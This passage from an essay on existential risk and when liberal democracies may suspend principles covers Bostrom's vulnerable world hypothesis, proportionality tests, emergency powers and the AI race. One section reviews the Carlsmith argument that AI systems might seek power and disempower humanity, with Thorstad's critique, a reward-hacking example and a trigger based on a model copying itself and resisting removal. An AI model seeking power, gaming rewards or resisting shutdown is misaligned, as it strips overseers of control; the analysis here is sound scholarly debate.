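Cremer and Kemp object mainly to who supplies the figures. They argue that a small and unusual group has shaped the study of existential risk and built its values into the definitions. The group, whose outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach", believes we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, hopes humans will give rise to beings with better lives, and thinks effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. The definition of existential catastrophe that this group made standard includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. A billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would therefore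 count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Few people seem to share this outlook. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers accepted any form of consequentialism, and the techno-utopian approach relies on one particular form. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide a disproportionate share of its funding. Its members also have political influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General adopted the idea of existential risk, and Boris Johnson cited one of the field's leading authors while he was Britain's prime minister.

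Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Whether a virus can spread through the air doesn't depend on who studies it. Their objection is therefore weaker against estimates of p and r than against estimates of D, T and c, which express how much people value different things. A specialist in pathogens is no better placed than anyone else to say how many years of universal surveillance would be as bad as a pandemic. Understanding a technology also doesn't qualify anyone to estimate a, which requires knowing how governments behave. Cremer and Kemp want to separate research on how catastrophes happen from the ethics of how bad they would be, and to let a much wider public judge the resulting policies. The separation cannot be complete, because researchers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe until someone has decided what counts as one.

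### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a reason to think that p may be high for some technology not yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck.

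Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of glass and some metal had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, any government that wanted to prevent explosions would have had to confiscate glass and batteries and raid people's homes.

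The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop a determined individual, and states cannot reliably cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A 15% death toll would be more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu together. But humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, so a permanent tyranny might be worse.

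Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, each named after an imaginary case:

- *Easy nukes* (Type 1): individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction, and some of them use it.
- *Safe first strike* (Type 2a): a few powerful actors have the means and a strong incentive to use it, as the superpowers would have had in the Cold War if whoever attacked first could have destroyed the other's missiles.
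- *Worse global warming* (Type 2b): a great many people each gain by doing something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation.
- *Surprising strangelets* (Type 0): a technology that everyone thinks worth using turns out to have a hidden and disastrous flaw. The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment could convert the planet into an exotic form of matter.

Bostrom cites a real miscalculation as evidence for the last type. The Manhattan Project's physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Their prediction was too low because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

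He then considers how to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping invention altogether is unrealistic and would be disastrous, and changing people's motives would fail against a weapon that a single person could use. The only two changes that would give general protection are policing that stops nearly every attempt at mass destruction in advance and a global authority able to make states cooperate.

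To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload what they record. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output, and Bostrom thinks savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it. This estimate does not include c, the loss of liberty.

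Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says he has given one reason for stronger surveillance and world government while saying almost nothing about their dangers, which he accepts may be serious. He gave the "freedom tag" a deliberately Orwellian name. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. He also limits his argument to the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, but a system with that capacity could suppress other acts too. And he allows that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could impose the remedy by means that are not fully legitimate.

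Bostrom's argument about timing is the most troubling part of his case for a liberal. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. The state might therefore have to build the system before anyone could identify the threat, and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by forestalling a worse one begun in a panic. This assumes that the people controlling the system would still be careful when the panic came.

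### What the hypothesis can justify

According to the hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely "at some point". That could be in ten years or in a thousand, so even someone certain that the hypothesis is true would not know p for the period in which a particular measure would operate. The certain loss, by contrast, starts when the cameras are switched on and recurs every year. The hypothesis alone could justify research and preparation, but a government would need evidence about a particular technology to justify more.

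The remedy also has to fit the type of vulnerability. Universal monitoring could remove much of the danger in *easy nukes*, but Bostrom doubts it would help with *safe first strike*. He thinks it might even make matters worse, since states with firm control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could be a vulnerability of the second kind, because each developer might launch an unsafe system to avoid losing its lead. Monitoring private citizens would do little to stop such a race, though it might catch someone using AI to make a weapon.

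In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that engineers develop new technologies step by step from existing ones, rather than drawing them at random from an urn. Researchers could therefore map which lines of work lead towards dangerous inventions and steer away from those, just as a mechanic can repair a car without monitoring every part because he knows how the parts fit together. Ćirković presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a criticism, but the earlier warning it would give weakens Bostrom's case for building the monitoring system in advance. Ćirković admits that a full map is a long way off, and a map that showed where the worst weapons lay would be dangerous to publish.

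His second addition is that oppression helps create the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance slowly turned a society totalitarian, it could radicalise more people and increase the danger it was meant to reduce. A novel is weak evidence for this, and Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that the effect would have to be large to matter. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from widely available weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether such a weapon would need one user or thousands to cause devastation. By the same logic, doubling their number should raise the risk only modestly. The effect could still outweigh the benefits of a surveillance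 system that angered many people and caught few.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt his lifelong belief that open science should always continue. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks many disputes about AI and biology depend on which hypothesis people assume. He also observes that a discovery's danger depends on facts that could have been different. For instance, whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems respond to it. A society can change some of these facts, for example with vaccines, and so lower p without surveillance. Nielsen wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions while directing effort towards protective technology, perhaps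 through a tax on dangerous AI somewhat like a carbon tax, but he admits that he does not know how to do this.

### Whether survival could outweigh equal votes

Porter and Gibbons base their case against guaranteeing equal political rights on the same concern with survival. They rely on an imaginary choice that Rawls called the "original position". People in this position must pick principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and nobody would want their ancestors to have gambled with humanity's survival.

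Nobody can compare governments by waiting to see whether humanity dies out, so people in the original position have to ask how well each system handles distant, unlikely and complicated problems in general. They would know that a single vote almost never decides an election, which gives voters little reason to study the issues or question comfortable beliefs, and that politicians gain most from benefits that appear before the next election. They would also know that some untried system might do better. Legislators chosen by lot would not have to seek re-election, and a system that gave better-informed citizens more influence might make fewer mistakes. People in the original position could therefore drop the guarantee of equal votes and let societies experiment with systems that respect all of Rawls's other requirements. Porter and Gibbons think that citizens with less political power could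 accept this, because it would better protect their lives and their remaining liberties.

Porter and Gibbons anticipate the reply that democracies could reform themselves, for example by appointing ombudsmen for future generations or reserving seats for the young. They answer that such reforms might merely replace ignorant short-termism with "ignorant and irrational long-termism". Another reply relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group of voters will very probably choose correctly if each votes independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. Porter and Gibbons doubt that real voters meet either condition on questions like these.

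The argument sets a very low standard of proof. Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on a series of horse races after seeing one horse limp past with three legs in casts. Even without seeing the other horses, the bettor has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. But one can doubt that any institution is always the best at reducing every risk, and if that doubt counts against guaranteeing equal votes, it also counts against guaranteeing free speech or fair trials. Porter and Gibbons accept that other requirements might also have to be dropped if they made survival less likely. Their comparison also leaves out that the alternatives have hardly ever been tried. They grant that today's democracies may outperform today's non-democracies, most of which are authoritarian, and their case depends on liberal systems without equal votes that exist mainly in theory.

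Their own definition of catastrophe makes the difficulty worse, because it includes permanent oppression. A political system that lowered the risk of extinction but made an unremovable tyranny more likely might increase the total risk. People without an equal vote have less power to remove rulers who begin to violate their other rights. The proposed principles forbid such violations, and independent courts might prevent some of them, but the vote is one of the main things that keeps the risk of tyranny low. Experiments would not easily settle the question. An unlikely disaster would probably not happen during a trial under any system, and the rulers being tested might be able to decide when the trial ended.

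The argument gives a democracy a reason to consider changes such as adding a chamber chosen by lot, through its normal constitutional amendment procedure. It doesn't support an official who bypasses the legislature in a crisis, because it addresses which constitutions could be just, not when someone may break one. Cremer and Kemp draw almost the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. Since nobody knows which risks are worth taking, they think it highly dangerous to let a tiny minority decide for everyone.

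### How likely an AI catastrophe is

There is no generally accepted value of p for AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord published an estimate, reported by Porter and Gibbons, that the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century is about one in six. He is one of several writers who consider AI the largest single source of that risk. By contrast, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that one of the two main arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe has not been established, and notes that the other has also been challenged.

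Thorstad examines a version of the argument that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021 and restated in 2025. It has six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue their own goals, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than faulty ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people. Their power will grow until humanity has lost control of its future, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

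Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. To take invented figures again, a reader who gives every step a 90% chance arrives at 53% for the whole argument, while one who gives every step 60% arrives at less than 5%. Two people can therefore disagree only moderately about each step and still produce estimates more than ten times apart. (Neither figure covers catastrophes that might come about in some other way.)

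Thorstad focuses on the steps about faulty goals and power-seeking. Power is useful for almost any goal, but an AI system would not necessarily pursue it whatever the consequences. Thorstad would find money useful too, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity.

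Defenders of the argument cite cases where training has gone wrong. In one, a system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such failures come mostly from simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave when acting on its own. Thorstad is more persuasive against attempts to prove mathematically that most of the goals an agent could have would lead it to resist shutdown. Training does not pick goals at random, so the number of possible harmful goals does not show that a trained system is likely to have one. Similarly, a decent person is unlikely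 to harm an old woman at a road crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

Even if Thorstad is right on every point, p could still be large, because he has shown only that the argument is unproven. Governments reasonably insure against dangers that nobody has proved. In the earlier example, if the measure adds a 5% risk of tyranny, it breaks even when the chance of disaster is 8%. Two people could accept all of Thorstad's criticisms and still disagree, one putting that chance at 10% and supporting the measure, the other putting it at 1% and opposing it. At 1% the measure would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5, so a policy both people could support would have to take away less than half as much liberty and add almost no risk of tyranny.

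## Whether a less illiberal measure would work

The break-even rule compares an exceptional measure with doing nothing exceptional. But a government nearly always has other options, and a measure that does better than nothing may still do worse than a milder one. Judges in many countries check for this by applying the proportionality test to laws that limit rights.

### The four steps

German courts developed the test, and courts in Canada, Britain and much of Europe now use versions of it. It usually has four steps:

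- *Aim*: the measure must serve a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right.
- *Suitability*: it must actually help to achieve that purpose.
- *Least restrictive means*: no milder measure would do the job.
- *Balance*: the good it does must outweigh the harm to the people whose rights it limits.

A measure must pass every step of the test, so an important aim cannot excuse a useless measure. Canada's Supreme Court set out its version of the test in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found a man with eight small vials of hashish oil, and a statute presumed that anyone who possessed an illegal drug meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The judges agreed that fighting the drug trade was an important aim, but they struck down the presumption at the second step because having a small amount of a drug does not show that someone is a dealer.

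Britain's highest court decided a 2004 case on the third step. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had let the government detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely and without trial. Macdonald (2009) recounts in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* that most of the judges accepted that Britain faced a public emergency, though several had misgivings. Eight of the nine still ruled against the government, mainly because it was managing the threat from British suspects without locking them up. If the government did not need to detain British suspects, Baroness Hale reasoned, "it cannot be necessary to lock up the foreigners". The judges could reach this conclusion by noticing that the government treated the same danger in two different ways, without working out for themselves how likely an attack was.

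Courts disagree about how effective a milder measure must be. Under the strict version of the third step, common in Germany, it must be as effective as the government's measure. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), Britain's Supreme Court asked instead whether a milder measure would serve the aim "without unacceptably compromising" it. The difference matters a great deal for drastic measures such as total surveillance, which will nearly always be slightly more effective than any alternative.

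### Monitoring every laboratory user

Suppose a government fears that someone in a biology laboratory will release an engineered virus and start a pandemic. It proposes to film all laboratory users continuously and have software flag suspicious behaviour. The alternative is to license laboratories and their staff, register purchases of dangerous materials, inspect the laboratories, and get warrants to search the homes and offices of particular suspects.

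Preventing a pandemic is clearly an important enough aim, but the government must state it that narrowly. If it instead stated its aim as knowing everything that happens in laboratories, only universal monitoring could achieve it, so universal monitoring would automatically pass the third step.

The monitoring is probably suitable too. If there are 50,000 laboratory users, five of whom mean harm, and the software catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, it would flag about 500 innocent people and four or five guilty ones. Investigators could work through a list that long, so the measure would help, though it would somewhat burden the innocent people it flagged. It would miss anyone who built a laboratory in a garage, but so would licensing.

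At the third step, the best argument for monitoring is the threat from trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, although an outside review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. An insider like this would hold a licence, and no judge would have grounds for a warrant until it was too late. Monitoring might therefore remove more of the danger. The figures below are invented and use the same scale as before. The disaster scores 100 and has a 5% chance of happening.

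| Measure | Share of danger removed | Expected loss prevented | Certain loss of liberty | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring every laboratory user | 70% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Licensing, inspections and warrants | 60% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Licensing, inspections and warrants, plus filming wherever staff handle the most dangerous pathogens | 68% | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Universal monitoring is better than doing nothing if it adds less than about 4% to the risk of a tyranny, counted as a loss of 60. It is worse than licensing even if it adds no such risk, because it prevents only 0.5 more in losses and takes away 0.8 more in liberty. Filming only the most dangerous work is better than either. The staff have chosen to do that work, and the law could keep the recordings sealed until a judge allowed an inspector to open them.

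Universal monitoring would still pass the strict version of the third step, because no milder measure removes the full 70%. The outcome would then depend on the fourth step. A British court could reject monitoring earlier by deciding that the last two percentage points of protection were not vital.

Higher stakes can change the answer. If the disaster were ten times as bad, universal monitoring would be better than licensing as long as it added less than 7% to the risk of tyranny. To be better than filming only the most dangerous work, it would have to add less than about 0.7%. So a government that has not looked hard for a middle option can overestimate tenfold how much added risk of tyranny is justified.

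### The image of balance

Waldron (2010) warns in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* that talk of "balancing" liberty against security, which the fourth step invites, has a "treacherous logic". It starts with easy cases in which everyone becomes a little less free and a little safer, such as taking off our shoes at the airport or wearing seatbelts as the law requires. In a harder case, a passenger makes a fuss after seeing some Muslim men praying before a flight, and the airline removes them. The men lose liberty, while she gains whatever safety there was to gain. Waldron thinks this is a different kind of trade, because rights exist to limit what a majority may take from a few people for its own benefit, and they cannot do so if the majority may weigh them against that benefit too.

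The people who lose liberty to counter-terrorism may lose safety too. In July 2005, London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician.

In the laboratory example, everyone gives up some privacy to the filming and everyone is safer from a pandemic, but the burden is less evenly shared than at the airport because the 500 people wrongly flagged lose far more than the rest. If the software flagged foreign researchers more often, the heaviest burden would fall on people who cannot vote. A single figure for lost liberty hides these differences. Sanchez (2011), who writes about privacy and surveillance, similarly objects that talk of a balance assumes somebody has already reduced very different interests to a common measure, when usually nobody has.

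The image also suggests that more security must mean less liberty. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend this assumption by arguing that advanced democracies rarely miss a chance to improve security without reducing liberty. Macdonald doubts this. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials inspected only 5% of them. Stores of nuclear material were also poorly guarded, and guarding them better would have restricted hardly anyone. Similarly, a government has a weak case for putting cameras in laboratories if it has not paid for good locks and stock checks there.

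It also matters whether the measure increases security at all. Waldron, in *Safety and security*, points out that people want to be free from fear as well as from danger, and that fear and danger do not always rise and fall together. Suppose Americans in 2006 had feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel. Waldron thinks it would be condescending for their government to ignore that fear, but some of them might not have felt safe until it had imprisoned every young Muslim man. At the second step, then, officials should have to say whether a measure reduces the danger or only the fear. This is especially hard to check when the disaster has never happened, because there is no record of attacks in which to look for an improvement.

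The strongest reply to Waldron is that nobody can enjoy any right without security, so it makes little sense to accept danger for the sake of rights. Waldron considers this argument, drawing on Henry Shue, in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009). But it supports only enough security for people to use their rights, not every further increase. It also applies to security against the state, which a monitoring system might reduce.

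### Dangers that grow slowly

Looking for milder measures takes time, and an emergency may not leave any. This is one reason Walzer required a danger to be imminent as well as terrible. While the danger is still distant, a less drastic measure may turn up. But a threat can require action now without being imminent. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his captive in a week, and the captive's only chance to fight back is tonight. The captive would be foolish to wait. People who want drastic early action on a technology believe society is in the captive's position.

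But the captive knows what the kidnapper intends and that there will be no second chance, whereas a society facing a new technology usually knows neither. The danger may grow for ten years without becoming imminent on any particular day. The last chance to prevent it may pass unnoticed, for example if a thief copies an AI model and nobody understands until later what the model can do. Acting early is also easier, because there are fewer laboratories, investors and users to restrain, but the evidence for acting is weaker.

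Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024 his company, Anthropic, believed AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. He thinks laws written then would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers, though an AI company also has a commercial reason to think so. Anthropic's voluntary safety rules had the same fault. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, the least important ones could take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents.

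That is a sensible answer to the problem of timing. When the evidence is poor, measures that improve it are usually the least restrictive ones available, and they make later measures easier to justify or reject. Carpenter (2026) suggests another such measure in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But even mild early action takes resources. Schmidtz observes in *Global Crises* that resources spent preparing for one crisis are not available for another, so preparing always involves deciding what to ignore.

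A government could drop the requirement of imminence and act whenever it thought it had its last chance, but the official who decides which chance is the last will often be the one who wants to act. In 2011, the US Justice Department drew up a legal justification for killing American citizens abroad who were leaders of al-Qaeda. The department argued that a threat could count as imminent without clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future, which stripped the word of most of its meaning.

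Frazier warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026) that growing fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. American experience partly supports this warning. In 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the southern border, as Goitein recounts in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Unlawful crossings were near a forty-year low, and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this", explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

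Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, thinks that "the window to control AI is closing". If she is right, a government that waits for an undeniable emergency may act too late to do anything useful. But her remedy is legislation, which Frazier's warning does not cover. The two positions conflict only if someone wants to use emergency powers because Congress has not acted.

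The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend using emergency powers for good causes outside national security. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, accuse them of inviting presidents to abuse these powers for ends they like. Chachko and Linos reply, on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, that their proposed test is for courts in stable democracies and applies only where judges actively review the measures and the measures have a clear end date. These conditions would reduce the danger Frazier describes, but judges would still need a way to tell whether an AI emergency had begun.

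A legislature can help by deciding in advance what would count as an emergency. In November 2026, politicians in California and Congress proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. A better law would name the evidence that triggers the power and the official who may use it, and would require companies to test the shutdown procedure. For instance, the power might apply when an independent tester finds that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Officials would then have to show that this had happened, which is easier to check than a claim that disaster is near.

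### Whether democracy is too slow

Many defenders of exceptions would say that no legislature can write such a law in time. Amodei agrees that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. In four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass one law. But he does not conclude that anyone should bypass Congress. He thinks legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

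Amodei asks instead for faster legislation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. He bases the proposal on the agency that certifies aircraft. This would be ordinary regulation, like the law on safety tests discussed earlier. He adds that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He does not say which ones, so his essay cannot be used to defend them.

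Kornbluh blames the regulatory process more than Congress. Congress usually passes a vague law and leaves an expert agency to fill in the details. She thinks industry influence and slow procedure had already weakened this method before the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She wants Congress to write specific duties and firm deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress has done this for hazardous waste. Citizens could sue to enforce the rules. Under such a law, companies would no longer benefit from delay, and nobody would have to set aside a liberal principle.

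Legislatures can also act quickly, although Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism law shows why they usually should not. Parliament passed it about a month after the government introduced the bill. The law allowed the indefinite detention of foreigners, and judges did not rule against that power until three years later.

Experts with special authority are not always faster. German scientists validated a test for COVID-19 on 13 January 2020. Schmidtz cites the health-policy writer Michael Cannon, who reports that the US drug regulator barred public health officials from using such tests for months. For a time it approved only the test made by the government's disease-control agency, which had contaminated its laboratory and sent out useless kits. The delay came from giving one body the sole authority to decide, not from voters or Congress.

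It is reasonable to call a legislature too slow if it has had no time to consider a danger. But people sometimes make the same complaint when the legislature has considered a proposal and rejected it. Congress, for example, had repeatedly refused to fund Trump's border wall. An official who goes ahead after such a refusal is overruling the legislature.

### Environmental authoritarianism

Environmental thinkers have been arguing about democracy's slowness since the 1970s. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty to ensure humanity's survival because technology has given them the power to destroy the conditions of human life. He thought we should give more weight to bad forecasts when forecasts conflict. Jonas doubted that democracies would impose the necessary sacrifices on current voters for the sake of future people, who cannot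 vote. He thought a well-meaning and well-informed autocracy would find this easier, but he had little confidence that real autocracies would fit that description. The communist governments he considered were as devoted to industrial growth as their rivals.

The economist Robert Heilbroner reluctantly predicted in 1974 that only authoritarian governments might manage the coming scarcity. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith argued for government by experts.

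The political theorist Ross Mittiga gives the most careful recent version in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022). Mittiga divides legitimacy, a government's right to rule, into two parts. The more basic part is the ability to keep people safe. The other includes democracy and individual rights, which also matter greatly. A government can normally have both, but they may conflict in an emergency, and Mittiga thinks safety then takes priority. Mittiga's example is the pandemic, when many people accepted severe limits on movement and association as legitimate. Mittiga argues that climate change is a graver threat, so it could eventually justify similar measures, such as barring climate deniers from office or overturning popular votes against carbon taxes. Mittiga regards this as a reason to act early, so that governments never have to choose between safety and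 democracy or individual rights.

One reply is that the pandemic supports a weaker conclusion than Mittiga draws. Elected parliaments authorised many of the restrictions, courts reviewed them, and voters could later remove the people responsible. Staying at home for a month under such a law is very different from losing the power to vote against a tax. Another reply is that safety can justify authoritarian rule only if such rule makes people safer. The philosopher Dan Shahar, in *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015), argues that its defenders have not shown that it would. Listing democracy's failures is not enough, because rulers whom nobody can remove may also lack the knowledge or the desire to protect the environment.

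Scholars disagree even about whether democracies have failed on climate. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin 2024) contrasts Henry Shue, who calls political action so far "shamefully and pathetically unambitious", with William MacAskill, who sees great progress, though both are probably looking at much the same record. McLaughlin thinks the worst climate scenarios are most relevant to what citizens may do in protest and resistance. Mittiga uses the same danger to justify more power over citizens, so we cannot tell from the size of a threat alone who should have more freedom to act.

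The evidence on whether democracies or autocracies do better on climate is mixed. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracies made stronger commitments on climate policy, but found no clear effect of democracy on emissions. China, the most important autocracy, has installed more wind and solar power than any other country, but it also burns more than half of the world's coal. An autocracy can evidently build very fast, but its rulers' aims determine what it builds.

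Democracy's record is strongest on preventing famine. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1958 and 1961 while local officials reported huge harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. Schmidtz describes the general problem that subordinates in a long chain of command tell their superiors what they want to hear. This is a serious objection to secret or unchallengeable control of a dangerous technology, where a hidden error could be fatal.

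But famines are sudden and visible, and Sen also noted that democratic India, which prevented them, did much worse against chronic hunger. A technological danger that builds up over years may be more like chronic hunger. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 shows one way a democracy can deal with such a problem. It requires governments to set a legally binding limit on emissions for each five-year period, years in advance and with advice from an independent committee. Britain's emissions are now about half their 1990 level, though the move away from coal began long before the Act, and Parliament can still repeal it.

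## The argument that a worse power will otherwise win

According to the competition argument, a democracy that keeps all its principles may lose a powerful technology to a foreign power that shares none of them, and may then be unable to preserve those principles. The democracy can regulate the technology at home, but its laws won't stop a foreign rival, just as Parliament can limit Britain's emissions but not those of other countries.

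### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. The technology will give whoever has it first decisive power over everyone else.
2. A rival is close enough to get it first.
3. The rival would use that power worse than a liberal democracy would.
4. Setting a liberal principle aside would improve the democracy's chance of winning.
5. The society that wins will still be liberal.

The first, second and fourth claims are empirical. The third combines facts about how a government behaves with a moral judgement about which abuses are worse, and the fifth is a forecast about institutions. The exception loses its justification if any of the five is false.

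In June 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for superintelligent AI to give its first owner such an advantage. The technology would have to improve too suddenly for other states to keep up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not defenseless. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei suggests that AI might do this by, for example, finding missile submarines or disabling the satellites that detect launches, though he admits that these things may not be feasible.

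Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that people rarely explain what the lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while another uses AI in more of its factories. Armed drones require minerals, energy and trained engineers, which a better model does not supply. Good evidence for the first premise would be a specific action, such as a cyberattack on the other side's weapons, that the other side could not detect, counter or recover from, and a higher place in a ranking of models would not be enough.

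The second premise supports an exception only if the gap between the democracy and its rival falls within a fairly narrow range. If the rival is far behind, the democracy can win under its ordinary laws, and if the two are level, an exception may not produce a useful lead. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI, but several years behind in mass-producing the most advanced chips. A government can and should keep checking such estimates, because they can change, as they did for the atomic scientists in 1944.

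The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Restricting chip exports to China probably slows China down, but states have long regulated exports, so this requires no exception to liberal principles. Someone who wants a secret crash programme has to show that the secrecy would help, not just the money. Secrecy might keep discoveries from the rival, but Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security measures could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few guarded places would make it easier to destroy in one attack.

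### Amodei's version

Amodei makes the competition argument but tries to limit what it can justify. His January essay describes four uses of AI that could help a government seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI against the Uyghurs. Democracies are his second concern, ahead of AI companies and other autocracies with large data centres. He believes only comparably powerful AI could protect a country against these uses, so he wants to arm democracies with it.

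He says democracies must not use AI for defence in ways that "make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a democracy's own people. He leaves autonomous weapons and strategic planning to judgement, because democracies have legitimate defensive uses for both. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without needing anyone else to obey their orders.

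The rule restrains governments much more at home than abroad. Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He does not say whether they may use propaganda and mass surveillance to do it.

In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, but would otherwise keep full control of their own affairs. Countries that aren't natural allies could join if they met the standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually would. He also made the domestic limits stricter. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, perhaps give judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for those used elsewhere, and stop the government from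 buying Americans' data in bulk to analyse it.

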